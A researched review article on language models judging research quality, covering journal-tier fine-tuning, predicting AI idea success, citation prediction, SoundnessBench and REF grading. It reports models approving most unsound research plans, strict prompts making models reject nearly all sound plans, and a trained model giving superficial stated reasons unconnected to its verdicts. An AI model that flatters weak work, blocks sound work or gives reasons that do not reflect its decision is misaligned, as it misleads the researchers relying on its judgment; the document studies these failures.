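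A low ECE alone doesn't show good judgment, because a model that guessed at random among four equally common labels and always reported 25% confidence would have an ECE near zero. The stronger evidence is that confidence separated the fine-tuned models' right answers from their wrong ones. When Gong and colleagues kept only the tenth of verdicts with the highest confidence, an average of 94.6% were correct, although that tenth is only 12 pitches in management and 20 in each other field. An editor could use the confidence of such a model, but not GPT-5.5's, to sort the clear cases and send the rest to reviewers.

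### What the models learned from the labels

The simplest explanation for these gains is that fine-tuning teaches a model where the boundaries between the four labels lie and how common each label is. Knowing how common they are helps little here, because all four are equally common, but better boundaries help more. By the rough estimate given earlier, a judge who ranks pitches as well as GPT-5.2 High did in the pairwise test would grade about 46% correctly with the best possible boundaries. In management, better boundaries could therefore account for more than half of the increase from the frontier models' average of 31% to the fine-tuned models' 55–59%. The rest must come from better discrimination between pitches, and fine-tuning did raise GPT-4.1's score on pairs, where boundaries don't matter, from 76% to 84%.

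Most of what the models learned applied to a single field. When trained only on management, the three smaller models averaged 32–33% in the other seven fields, 6 or 7 points above their untrained versions. Models trained on the field they were grading gained 33 to 37 points. The labels, the prompt and the even split were the same in every field, so a model that had mainly learned a general scale would have graded the other fields well too. Some of the shortfall came from misplaced boundaries between labels, since the management models used "strong" too often and "limited" too rarely in other fields.

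This field-specific knowledge probably includes the topics that journals in each tier cover. In economics, the "fair" tier includes the *Journal of Economic History* and the *European Journal of Health Economics*, and the "limited" tier includes *Agricultural Economics* and *Post-Soviet Affairs*. The top tier, "exceptional", consists of five general journals that publish on almost anything. The fine-tuned Qwen3-30B did best where a pitch's subject could reveal its journal. Its "fair" verdicts on economics pitches were correct 97% of the time and its "limited" verdicts 91% of the time, but only 48% of its "strong" verdicts were correct, and it found only 46% of the exceptional pitches.

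Psychology, where fine-tuning worked best, has the same weakness. Its "fair" tier includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies* and its "limited" tier includes *Ecopsychology*, while two of its four top journals mainly publish reviews of earlier research. Gong and colleagues instead attribute the high score to the field's standardised way of writing papers. They also argue that surface cues don't reveal the tier, because untrained models score close to chance. That argument is weak, because an untrained model might well recognise a pitch as typical of the *Journal of Happiness Studies* without knowing that the benchmark puts that journal in the "fair" tier.

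In a further test in management, the team cut the pitches from 120–150 words to 40–60. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 kept most of its accuracy, but GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had evidently relied on something in the longer text, perhaps its description of theory and methods. A cheap fine-tuned model could therefore fail on the one-sentence ideas that people often type into a chat window.

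The other test used a version of Qwen3-30B trained on 3,368 pitches from older articles, published between 2015 and 2020. This version scored 46.7% on the 2025 benchmark, compared with 58.3% for the version trained on recent data. It rated about 50% more pitches exceptional than it should have. Gong and colleagues conclude that journals' standards have risen while the features of good work have stayed much the same. The smaller training set may also have contributed to the lower score.

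### Rewarding written reasoning

Gong and colleagues also trained models to reason about the management pitches. They used reinforcement learning, as in preference training, but rewarded correct labels instead of replies that people prefer. The model wrote out its reasoning and ended with a label naming a tier. The reward was 1 for the correct tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and 0 for any other. It was also 0 if the reasoning pointed to a different tier from the label. The model received hints on pitches it kept getting wrong during training, but not in the final test.

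This took up to a week on eight GPUs and reached 40.3% accuracy, well above the average for prompted frontier models but almost 15 points below the weakest model trained only on labels. When the reasoning and the final label agreed, accuracy was close to that of the label-trained models.

The reward may explain part of the gap. If every tier is equally likely to be right, choosing a middle tier earns an average of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40, while choosing the top or bottom tier earns 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.325. Training therefore favoured middle tiers when the model was unsure, but the benchmark counted only exact matches. The 40.3% therefore reflects this particular reward as well as the effect of writing out reasons.

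### Predicting which AI idea will work

Journal tier mixes novelty, importance and execution. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) looked more narrowly at whether an idea works in experiments. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and removed the results from the descriptions. They counted the idea that had won on more benchmarks as the better one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. Their system could also search older papers for related findings.

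Prompted GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% and the fine-tuned system 77.0%. Wen and colleagues asked about every pair twice, in both orders, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25%, while one that guessed once and kept the same choice in both orders would score 50%. So it is uncertain whether the prompted models were no better than random guessing, as Wen and colleagues describe them. If the order changed GPT-4.1's answer on a fifth of the pairs, for instance, it was right on 64% of the rest. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from the model learning to ignore the order.

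The comparison with people covered only 45 pairs, all about language models. Five researchers who knew the topic predicted the result for each pair, spending about nine minutes per prediction. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). A difference of seven pairs could easily be due to chance. The most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, would have reached 60.0%. On 33 pairs that included an unpublished idea, the system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

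Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts:

- It slightly favoured longer descriptions, but it could still pick out long ones that described weaker ideas.
- They added the names of famous laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to the losing ideas, and accuracy held up.
- Accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won.
- A language model suggested 289 further features that might sway the system, such as being more specialised. Average accuracy was 81.3% where the feature was more prominent in the winning idea and 68.5% where it wasn't.

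The last result suggests that surface features influence the system's answers somewhat but don't determine them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other shortcuts.

This target measures only likely success, which is one of four qualities people may mean when they ask whether an idea is "good". It therefore ranks a dull adjustment that gains half a point on most benchmarks above an original method that narrowly loses.

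The advantage of training may not extend to areas outside the training data. In a follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. It scored 77.1% on new pairs of the same kind, against 61.1% for a prompted GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. On leaderboards from other areas, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, both models scored about 46%. More reasoning helped GPT-5 a little on language tasks, raising its score from 57.7% at low effort to 61.1% at high.

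### Predicting citations

Prompted models do much better at predicting citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, paired papers of similar age from the same field and asked models which had been cited more, based on the titles, abstracts and dates. They trained models on about 720,000 pairs using reinforcement learning with written reasoning. Training raised the accuracy of their best model, built on a version of Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%. But GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% with only a prompt.

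The task is made easier by the wide citation gap in each test pair, where the more-cited paper has at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. A frontier model may also remember which papers became famous. But memory is a poor explanation for the gains from training, because Qwen3-30B also improved from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, and the team reports gains on papers published after the models' release.

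Tong and colleagues showed that the two Qwen3 models had learned something from training beyond broad topics and famous names, using a kind of check that the journal-tier benchmark lacks. They built 245 pairs of papers on closely matched topics and 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same academic. Training improved both models by 8 to 12 points on each set. After training, Qwen3-30B also predicted which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores with 88.5% accuracy, up from 76.8%.

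Citations still measure attention more than quality. A flawed paper on a popular topic can collect more citations than a careful paper on a less popular one. In one published example, the trained model's reasoning included "citation momentum" and how fast the topic was moving. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. Training on citations does little to teach a model to judge whether a study's method can answer its question.

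### Does spelling out a judgment spoil it?

Gong and colleagues explain their results through tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can use but can't put into rules. On this account, a field's sense of quality exists in thousands of editorial decisions, and no single editor could write it down. A prompt can't convey it, and a model loses it when it has to reason before judging. They cite psychological research from 1991 in which introspection made people's preferences and decisions worse.

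The training results fit this account at first sight. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the tasks differ.

| Study | Before training | Trained on verdicts alone | Trained with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, four tiers | 22.5–26.7% (three smaller models) | 55.0–59.2% | 40.3% |
| Wen and colleagues, pairs of AI ideas | 51.4% | 77.0% | 47.8–48.0% |
| Mule and colleagues, pairs of AI ideas | 20.1–25.3% | 77.1% | 68.9–72.7% |
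| Tong and colleagues, pairs of papers | 69.7% | no comparison | 82.7% |

Training on verdicts alone did better in all three direct comparisons, but each result has a more ordinary explanation. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to imitate its own reasoning, keeping only examples that had ended in the right answer. They suspect that much of this reasoning was unsound, since the model's accuracy was close to chance before training. Gong and colleagues used a reward that favoured the middle tiers. Training on verdicts also shows the model the right answer every time, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to find the answer before it can earn the full reward. Tong and colleagues' results show that large gains are possible with written reasoning.

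In Mule and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning model that was most accurate on language tasks stopped producing any reasoning partway through training. When the team penalised short replies, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. Another version reduced its reasoning to superficial claims, such as one idea being better because it was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Yet this version scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, against 63.4% for the model trained on verdicts alone. It seems to have learned to pick the better idea largely independently of the reasons it gave. This supports the tacit account's claim that a good verdict need not rest on reasons anyone can state, but not the claim that stating reasons ruins the verdict.

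The simpler explanation, that fine-tuning only teaches the scale and the frequency of each label, is also incomplete. Fine-tuning produced large gains on pairs in every study, even though choosing between two ideas involves no scale and showing each pair in both orders removes any benefit from favouring one position. In management, better use of the labels probably accounts for much of the improvement, and field-specific patterns for the rest.

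It is harder to tell whether those patterns should be called taste. The management editors averaged only 36.2%, even though they just had to give a label and didn't have to justify it. Gong and colleagues can reply that the knowledge belongs to the field as a whole and not to any one editor. But knowledge that no individual can state or reliably use is hard to tell from statistical regularities in what journals publish, including their preferred topics. Training one model on verdicts alone and another with written reasoning, then testing both on pitches matched by topic, would help distinguish the two.

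## Research plans judged sound or unsound before any experiment

A study is sound if it can answer its own question. Soundness depends more on the plan than journal tiers, benchmark results and citations do, since those depend partly on what happens after someone has an idea. A careful reader can often spot a missing comparison or an unsuitable measurement before anyone runs the experiment. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompted models can do the same. Under an ordinary prompt, 12 models on average approved 91.8% of the sound plans, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones.

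### How a conference paper becomes a plan

The plans come from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. ICLR reviewers score soundness separately from a paper's overall merit, on a scale that goes up to 4. Ho and colleagues began with 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 and built the benchmark in four steps:

1. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores.
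2. They labelled a paper sound if its average score was 3 or more and unsound if it was 2 or less. They dropped everything in between.
3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and the planned experiments from each paper, staying close to the original wording and leaving out the results.
4. GPT-5.4 split each extract into single claims, and another Google model checked each claim against the most relevant passages of the paper. A plan stayed in if the paper supported at least 70% of its claims, and about two-thirds of the plans passed.

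This left 641 sound plans and 458 unsound ones. One unsound plan, which scored 1.0, proposes replacing a standard component of a neural network with the absolute value function. Its experiments use only MNIST, an old and easy collection of handwritten digits.

The extraction may have made some weak papers look better than they were. In the absolute-value paper, the statement of limitations is barely grammatical, but the extracted hypothesis is clear and orderly. The models saw only the hypothesis and the experiments, so they missed signs of carelessness that the reviewers could see.

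### Approval under an ordinary prompt and a strict one

The standard prompt tells the model to act as an expert reviewer, write a step-by-step justification and then label the plan "low" or "high". "Low" means a vague hypothesis, missing comparisons, weak measurements or a fundamental flaw, and "high" means a clear hypothesis and rigorous, controlled experiments. The strict prompt uses the same labels but tells the model to choose "low" unless the evidence of rigour is clear, and to count missing information against the plan. Neither prompt contains a user's opinion or any hint of who wrote the plan, so a tendency to approve plans under these prompts is leniency rather than sycophancy.

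| Model | Unsound approved, standard | Sound approved, standard | Unsound approved, strict | Sound approved, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.9% | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | 98.4% | 26.6% | 55.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 86.2% | 84.6% | 49.7% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 98.1% | 23.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.4% | 92.5% | 16.2% | 32.4% |
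| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 73.4% | 90.6% | 4.4% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49.3% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

Nine of the 12 models approved more than 70% of the unsound plans under the standard prompt. The two newer OpenAI models were much harsher, but they also rejected about a quarter of the sound plans.

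The strict prompt cut the average false-positive rate from 74.0% to 19.9%, but approval of sound plans fell to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 plans. To test whether the strict prompt had exposed real flaws that the human reviewers missed, Ho and colleagues looked at the sound plans whose papers the conference had selected for a talk or a spotlight, which are less likely to be flawed. The models still rejected 61.3% of them, compared with 63.8% of all sound plans.

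A lenient judge's rejections are much more informative than its approvals. Across the benchmark, 58% of the plans are sound. That share is only slightly higher, about 65%, among the plans Opus approved under the standard prompt, but falls to about 12% among those it rejected.

### Separating discrimination from the threshold

These approval rates combine a judge's discrimination with its threshold. Psychologists faced the same problem when they studied how well people hear faint sounds, because some listeners say "yes" more readily than others. Signal detection theory is their solution, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the usual formulas:

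d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of sound plans that the judge approves, and F is the share of unsound plans it approves. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The theory assumes that every plan gives the judge an impression of quality, strong or weak, and that the judge approves the plan if the impression is above the judge's threshold. The impressions form two bell curves, one for sound plans and one for unsound plans. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A judge that can't tell sound plans from unsound ones has a d′ of 0. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two centres, and a negative value means the judge is lenient.

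Ho and colleagues don't report d′ or c, so the values here come from applying the formulas to their approval rates. For Claude Opus 4.6 under the standard prompt, H is 0.972 and F is 0.718. These correspond to 1.91 and 0.58 on the bell curve, so d′ is 1.91 − 0.58 = 1.33 and c is −(1.91 + 0.58) / 2, or about −1.24.

| Model and prompt | H | F | d′ | c | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 0.972 | 0.718 | 1.33 | −1.24 | 60.5% |
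| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 0.664 | 0.278 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 0.746 | 0.354 | 1.04 | −0.14 | 69.7% |

The strict prompt moved Opus's threshold from very lenient to almost neutral but did not improve its ability to tell sound plans from unsound ones, as measured by d′. Its macro F1 rose because it now used both labels, but its overall accuracy hardly changed, at about 68% under the standard prompt and 69% under the strict one. GPT-5.4's macro F1 was higher still, though its d′ was no higher than Opus's.

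Other summary scores can mislead in the opposite direction. The *SoundnessBench* leaderboard, published by Ho, Liu and colleagues, ranks models by their F1 score for sound plans alone. A judge that approved every plan would score 73.7%, higher than the 70.0% Opus scores under the strict prompt. Llama 3.3, which approves 98% of the unsound plans, also ranks above Opus under the strict prompt.

If Opus kept its d′ of 1.33 but had a neutral threshold, the formulas predict that it would approve about 25% of the unsound plans instead of 72%, along with 75% of the sound ones. Most of its false positives therefore come from a low threshold, and limited discrimination accounts for the rest. This helps interpret the social science test, where Opus put 87% of the pitches in one tier and nobody tested it on pairs, leaving it unclear whether it could tell the pitches apart. On machine-learning plans,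 at least, it has the highest d′ of the 12 models under the standard prompt and a very lenient threshold.

### What the calculation assumes

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the threshold only if both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. One approval rate for each kind of plan isn't enough to test whether they do, so the fall in Opus's d′ from 1.33 to 1.01 may not be real. If impressions of unsound plans varied about 1.3 times as widely as those of sound plans, the same discrimination would produce both values. Each value also has a sampling error of roughly ±0.2. The safe conclusion is that the strict prompt didn't improve Opus's discrimination and may have reduced it.

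The same holds for most of the other models. The calculation works for ten of the 12, but not for the two newer OpenAI models, which approved almost nothing under the strict prompt. Average d′ for the ten fell from 0.85 under the standard prompt to 0.64 under the strict one, and only Qwen3.5 122B improved, very slightly. The average threshold rose from −1.38 to 0.51. Kimi Linear's d′ was about zero under both prompts, so no threshold would make it useful for this task.

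The formulas don't work for GPT-5.4 under the strict prompt, because it approved no plans and an approval rate of zero corresponds to a point infinitely far down the bell curve. Researchers usually set d′ to 0 when both rates are zero, but that would be misleading here, because the same model separated the plans moderately well under the standard prompt. The strict prompt raised the model's approval threshold above every plan in the benchmark, so its approval rates couldn't show how well it distinguished between them.

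Instructions affect people in a similar way. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found a similar pattern in 13 models that had to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. Every model refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The type of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in refusal threshold that other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% of the corresponding variation in how well the models told dangerous requests from harmless ones. Refusing requests is a different task from judging research, but the result makes it less likely that strict prompting fails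 only on *SoundnessBench*.

Ho and colleagues tested only one strict prompt, and it was very harsh. A milder prompt might set a more useful threshold for rejecting plans, and one that listed specific flaws to look for might help the model tell sound plans from unsound ones. Simply telling a model to be tough will probably make it reject more good plans as well as more bad ones.

### Whether the labels are fair to the models

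The reviewers who supplied the labels had read whole papers, including the results. A sensible plan could have received a low soundness score because the authors carried it out badly or overstated their conclusions, which no model could know from the plan alone. If this happened often, some of the approvals behind the 74% false-positive rate would be reasonable.

Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the plans without seeing the papers. Problems with the reviewers' labels may explain some of the models' false positives, but the models still approved an average of 64.8% of the plans that these experts rejected on the same information.

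The published percentages imply that the experts and the reviewers gave the same label to 260 of the 327 plans, or about 80%, for a kappa slightly above 0.5. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4's kappa with the reviewers is about 0.39 under the standard prompt, the highest of any model. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of plans, but it suggests that people can infer the reviewers' judgment from a plan more accurately than these models can.

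Restricting the test to the 260 agreed plans reduced the false-positive rate only to 63.3%. Discrimination, measured by d′, improved for some models, rising from 1.04 to 1.28 for GPT-5.4 and from 1.30 to 1.86 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Noisy labels had probably lowered these models' scores on the full set, although the agreed plans may also be easier to judge.

In an earlier, smaller audit, two annotators checked a sample drawn from 60 plans for doubtful labels and leaked results. They found the label defensible in 84.6% of checks and no leak in 92.3%. A leak would normally help a model reject a plan that had failed, so leaks are a poor explanation for models approving too many plans.

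The benchmark also omits every paper with an average soundness score between 2 and 3, and every paper whose reviewers disagreed. Those are the hardest cases, so the values of d′ are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary mix of submissions. Someone asking a chatbot about a half-formed plan may well have one of these harder cases. The plans cover only machine learning, where most studies compare a new method with older ones on standard data. A model could do better or worse on a clinical trial or a historical study.

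### Memory, length and planted mismatches

The older papers may have been in some models' training data, since ICLR submissions and reviews are public. Remembering a bad review should make a model more likely to reject the plan, so memory would tend to make models look less lenient than they are. To limit this effect, Ho and colleagues looked separately at the 2026 submissions, using only models whose training data ended before those papers appeared. The false-positive rate was 77.5%, close to the 73.9% for the full benchmark. Hiding the names of the proposed methods changed the results by about one percentage point.

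Ho and colleagues also tried a rule that sorts plans only by length, with a cut-off halfway between the average lengths of sound and unsound plans. It approved 63.3% of the sound plans and 41.5% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues stress that the rule errs in the opposite direction from the models, rejecting too many sound plans. But its d′ is about 0.55, higher than Llama 3.3's 0.46 and not far below GPT-4o's 0.69. The rule has a small advantage because its cut-off was set using the labels. Even so, the weaker models add little beyond a word count, and part of the stronger models' discrimination may come from length or the amount of detail.

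GPT-5.4 can detect some flaws. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound plans and replaced the datasets and measurements with ones from an unrelated field, but kept the hypotheses. GPT-5.4 had approved 77% of the original plans but approved only 1% of the altered ones. By the same formulas, its d′ for these planted mismatches is about 3.1, three times its d′ for the benchmark's natural flaws. So GPT-5.4 compares the experiments with the hypothesis, but the test covers only one model, the harshest of the 12, and a kind of error that almost any attentive reader would notice.

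Natural flaws are less obvious. One unsound plan, FreeLM, proposes a small language model that needs no extra training for each new task. It would compare this model with much larger ones that had not been trained on the test tasks. ICLR's reviewers objected that the comparison was unfair because FreeLM's training included data from those tasks. The plan contains evidence of this, since one experiment tests FreeLM on a list of tasks and a later one removes two of them from the training data.

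GPT-5.4, Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved the plan. Gemini called the later experiment a rigorous test of generalisation. Opus wrote that comparing a small model with a huge one might not be entirely fair, but added that this could be "a feature showing efficiency". GPT-5.4 raised several concerns about fairness, including possible contamination of the training data, but concluded that the plan was closer to "high" than "low".

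A second unsound plan, MUTUD, claims that its speech-processing method will use less computation but lists no measurement of it. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission, called it important and approved the plan anyway. Opus suggested that the measurement "may be implicitly covered".

Ho and colleagues say these cases suggest that models notice weaknesses but give them too little weight, especially when a plan has familiar datasets and plenty of comparisons. That would mean the models' threshold for calling a plan unsound is too high. A third example complicates this explanation, because GPT-5.4 listed at least as many faults in a sound plan about protecting private data. If a model lists many faults in every plan, mentioning the right one doesn't show that it has recognised which fault is serious. Three hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens, and a model's written reasons may not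 be what produced its verdict.

The prompt's wording may have encouraged some of these approvals. Most papers that reach a leading conference have a clear hypothesis, some comparisons and standard measurements, so they fit the prompt's description of a "high" plan even when a reviewer would find them unsound. The choice between only two labels featured prominently in GPT-5.4's reasoning on FreeLM. The prompt also omits the proportion of unsound plans, which is four in ten.

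### Larger models and literature search

Ho and colleagues also tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 2 billion to 122 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The smallest approved 69.0% of the unsound plans, the 35-billion version 80.8%, and the largest 73.4%, so their conclusion that larger models are more permissive holds only up to 35 billion parameters. Between the 2-billion and 35-billion versions, approval of sound plans rose more than approval of unsound ones, from 71.8% to 92.8%. That raised d′ from about 0.1, which is close to guessing, to about 0.6. The 35-billion version was therefore more lenient but also better at telling sound plans from unsound ones, an improvement that the false-positive rate alone doesn't show.

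Access to earlier research didn't remove the leniency either. Ho and colleagues tried ScholarEval, a system that picks out the methods in a plan, searches for papers about them and uses what it finds to score each method from 0 to 10. In a set of 350 plans for which it found papers on every method, all the plans passed when the pass mark was 6 or lower. With a pass mark of 7, only 3% of the unsound plans failed.

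At a pass mark of 8, ScholarEval approved 73.3% of the sound plans and 66.0% of the unsound ones. Its macro F1 was 53.6%, compared with 47.5% for the standard prompt on the same plans, which Ho and colleagues call a modest improvement. The improvement again seems to come from using the two labels more evenly. ScholarEval's d′ is about 0.2, against roughly 0.6 for the standard prompt. With only 103 unsound plans, this difference in d′ could be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that searching the literature helped to separate sound plans from unsound ones. Knowing what others have done may help more in judging novelty than in judging whether an experiment tests its hypothesis.

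### Is preference training responsible?

*SoundnessBench* includes a nearly direct test of whether preference training makes models lenient. Ho and colleagues ran both the base version of Qwen3.5 35B, which was trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version, which was also trained as an assistant.

| Qwen3.5 35B | Unsound approved, standard | Sound approved, standard | Unsound approved, strict | Sound approved, strict |
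|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81.0% | 92.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 92.8% | 10.7% | 17.2% |

Under the standard prompt, the base and assistant-tuned versions of Qwen were about equally lenient, with thresholds of −1.16 and −1.17. If assistant training had made the model more agreeable in general, the tuned version should have approved more of the unsound plans, but the false-positive rates differed by only about one plan out of 458. Given sampling error, the true difference could be as large as about 5 percentage points. This is good evidence that most of Qwen's leniency predated its assistant training.

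The base version's response to the strict prompt is harder to interpret. It rejected nearly everything, so it could already follow an instruction about how to judge. But its training text may have included many conversations with earlier chatbots, and it could have picked up some of their habits from these without preference training of its own. A base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common would give a cleaner comparison.

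The result also may not hold for other models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each train their assistants differently, and GPT-5.4's threshold is far from those of Claude and Gemini. Even in Qwen, one stage of assistant training could have made the model more lenient and another stricter, leaving no net change.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows that the effect of this later training can depend heavily on the judgment being made. Laubrock compared six base models with their trained versions on two tasks. When the models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI, training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. In the two models with released versions from each training stage, this change came while the models were learning to imitate example replies, before preference training. When the models judged whether statements containing a negation were true, training corrected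 the answers of several base models that had done badly. A comparison on one task is therefore weak evidence of how assistant training affects judgment in general.

The Qwen comparison is evidence against the claim that preference training taught this model to approve weak plans regardless of who asks. It can't show whether assistant training makes models give in to a user or soften their verdicts in an ordinary answer.

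Gong's group corrected overly generous grades in finished models by fine-tuning them on a few thousand past decisions, but nobody has yet reported the same experiment with ICLR's soundness scores. Ho and colleagues suggest that a remedy for the leniency may have to come during or before pretraining, when the model learns from general text, but that doesn't follow from where the leniency began.

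## British research assessment grades and the value of asking many times

*SoundnessBench* asked models for one of two labels, so a lenient model could give the same approval to a plan it nearly rejected and one it rated far above the threshold. Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, recovers some of this lost detail by asking a chatbot to grade the same article many times and averaging the grades.

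His studies use the grades of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic national assessment of university research, which determines how the government divides its main research grant among universities. The grades are 1* (recognised nationally), 2* (recognised internationally), 3* (internationally excellent) and 4* (world-leading), and only 3* and 4* work earns funding. Two assessors normally agree on a grade for each article, using three criteria:

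- Originality is how far the work makes an important and innovative contribution to its field.
- Significance is its actual or potential influence on scholarship, policy or practice.
- Rigour is the coherence of the work and the strength of its methods.

One REF grade therefore combines newness, importance and soundness.

### The first test

In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?* (2024), Thelwall gave ChatGPT-4 the assessors' guidelines and 51 of his own articles, which he had already graded. Journals had rejected some of the articles, and he had thought others too weak to submit. He uploaded each article 15 times, each time in a new chat, because grades in one long chat tended to repeat.

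| Grade | ChatGPT's 765 answers | Thelwall's grades for the 51 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2* | 0% | 10% |
| 2* to 2.75* | 2.5% | 43% |
| 3* | 66.5% | 16% |
| Between 3* and 4* | 5% | 14% |
| 4* | 26% | 18% |

A single round of ChatGPT's answers had an average correlation of 0.281 with Thelwall's grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When he averaged all 15 answers for each article, the correlation rose to 0.509. Averaging brought ChatGPT's ordering of the articles closer to his, but the typical gap between its grades and his stayed at 0.8 of a grade.

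Most of the success came from distinguishing weak articles from the rest. Among the 34 articles that Thelwall had graded 2.5* or higher, the correlation was only 0.200, which could easily be chance. A narrower range of quality lowers any correlation, but the result resembles that of Gong and colleagues, whose prompted models were good at spotting the weakest pitches but close to guessing among the strongest. Thelwall was also grading his own articles, which he acknowledges is far from ideal.

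### How averaging recovers a ranking

Suppose a model gives these answers when it grades two articles many times:

| | 2* | 3* | 4* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 3.1 |
| Article B | 20% | 70% | 10% | 2.9 |

If someone asks once about each article, the grades will tie 53% of the time, article A will score higher 32% of the time, and article B will score higher 15% of the time. With 30 answers for each, A's average will be higher about nine times in ten. A majority vote would hide this difference, since 3* wins for both. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and explicit research quality score probabilities from ChatGPT*, likewise suggest that averaging works because it uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each grade.

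The standard formula for averaging noisy measurements predicts how much there is to gain:

r_k = r_1 × √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

Here r_1 is the correlation between a single answer and the human grades, k is the number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between one round of answers and another. In Thelwall's first test, r_1 was 0.281 and ρ was 0.245. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.52 for 15 answers, close to the 0.509 he found. It predicts 0.45 for five answers and 0.57 for an unlimited number, so most of the gain comes from the first few answers.

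The limit exists because averaging removes only the errors that vary from one answer to the next. If the model overrates every article by half a grade, A and B will average 3.6 and 3.4, which is the right order but too high for both. If it overrates only B, by 0.3 because it favours B's topic, B will average 3.2 and rank above A, and asking more often will make this wrong order more certain. Averaging can therefore improve discrimination, but it doesn't raise a low threshold.

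Researchers can use human grades to correct a model's general tendency to overrate articles. In a second study of the same 51 articles, *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models* (2024), Thelwall averaged 30 answers from GPT-4o for each article and fitted a straight line to predict his own grades from the averages. The line multiplies the average by 2.05 and subtracts 3.4, which turns a 3.0 into a 2.75. This reduced the typical error from 0.62 to 0.50 of a grade, compared with about 0.72 for giving every article the same middling grade. The true improvement is probably smaller, because he measured the error on the same articles he used to fit the line.

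### Abstracts and full texts

The second study also varied how much of each article the model was given. GPT-3.5 Turbo's averages had a correlation of 0.67 with Thelwall's grades when the model was given the title and abstract, and 0.63 when it was given the main text as well. With the title alone, the correlation was still 0.43, although a title contains almost no evidence of rigour. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.68 whether it was given abstracts or full texts.

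Thelwall also compared seven prompts, and the one that asked for a grade without reasons did much worse than the others. This differs from the social science results, where longer reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5, but the models and tasks were different too.

In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), including Thelwall, avoided the problem of an author grading his own work by using 58 articles from Sheffield's information school that colleagues had rated in a confidential internal review. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded each article 30 times. The average grades tended to rise with the human ratings, and full texts again gave no clear advantage over abstracts.

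Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the scores are guesses, since a real evaluation would need the full article. The evidence only partly supports this. With 58 articles, they could not establish which input was best, and they note that a published paper's abstract may summarise strengths that peer reviewers have already checked. But the written reports do suggest guesswork, because GPT-4o sometimes criticised an article for omitting details that were in the full text when it was given only the abstract.

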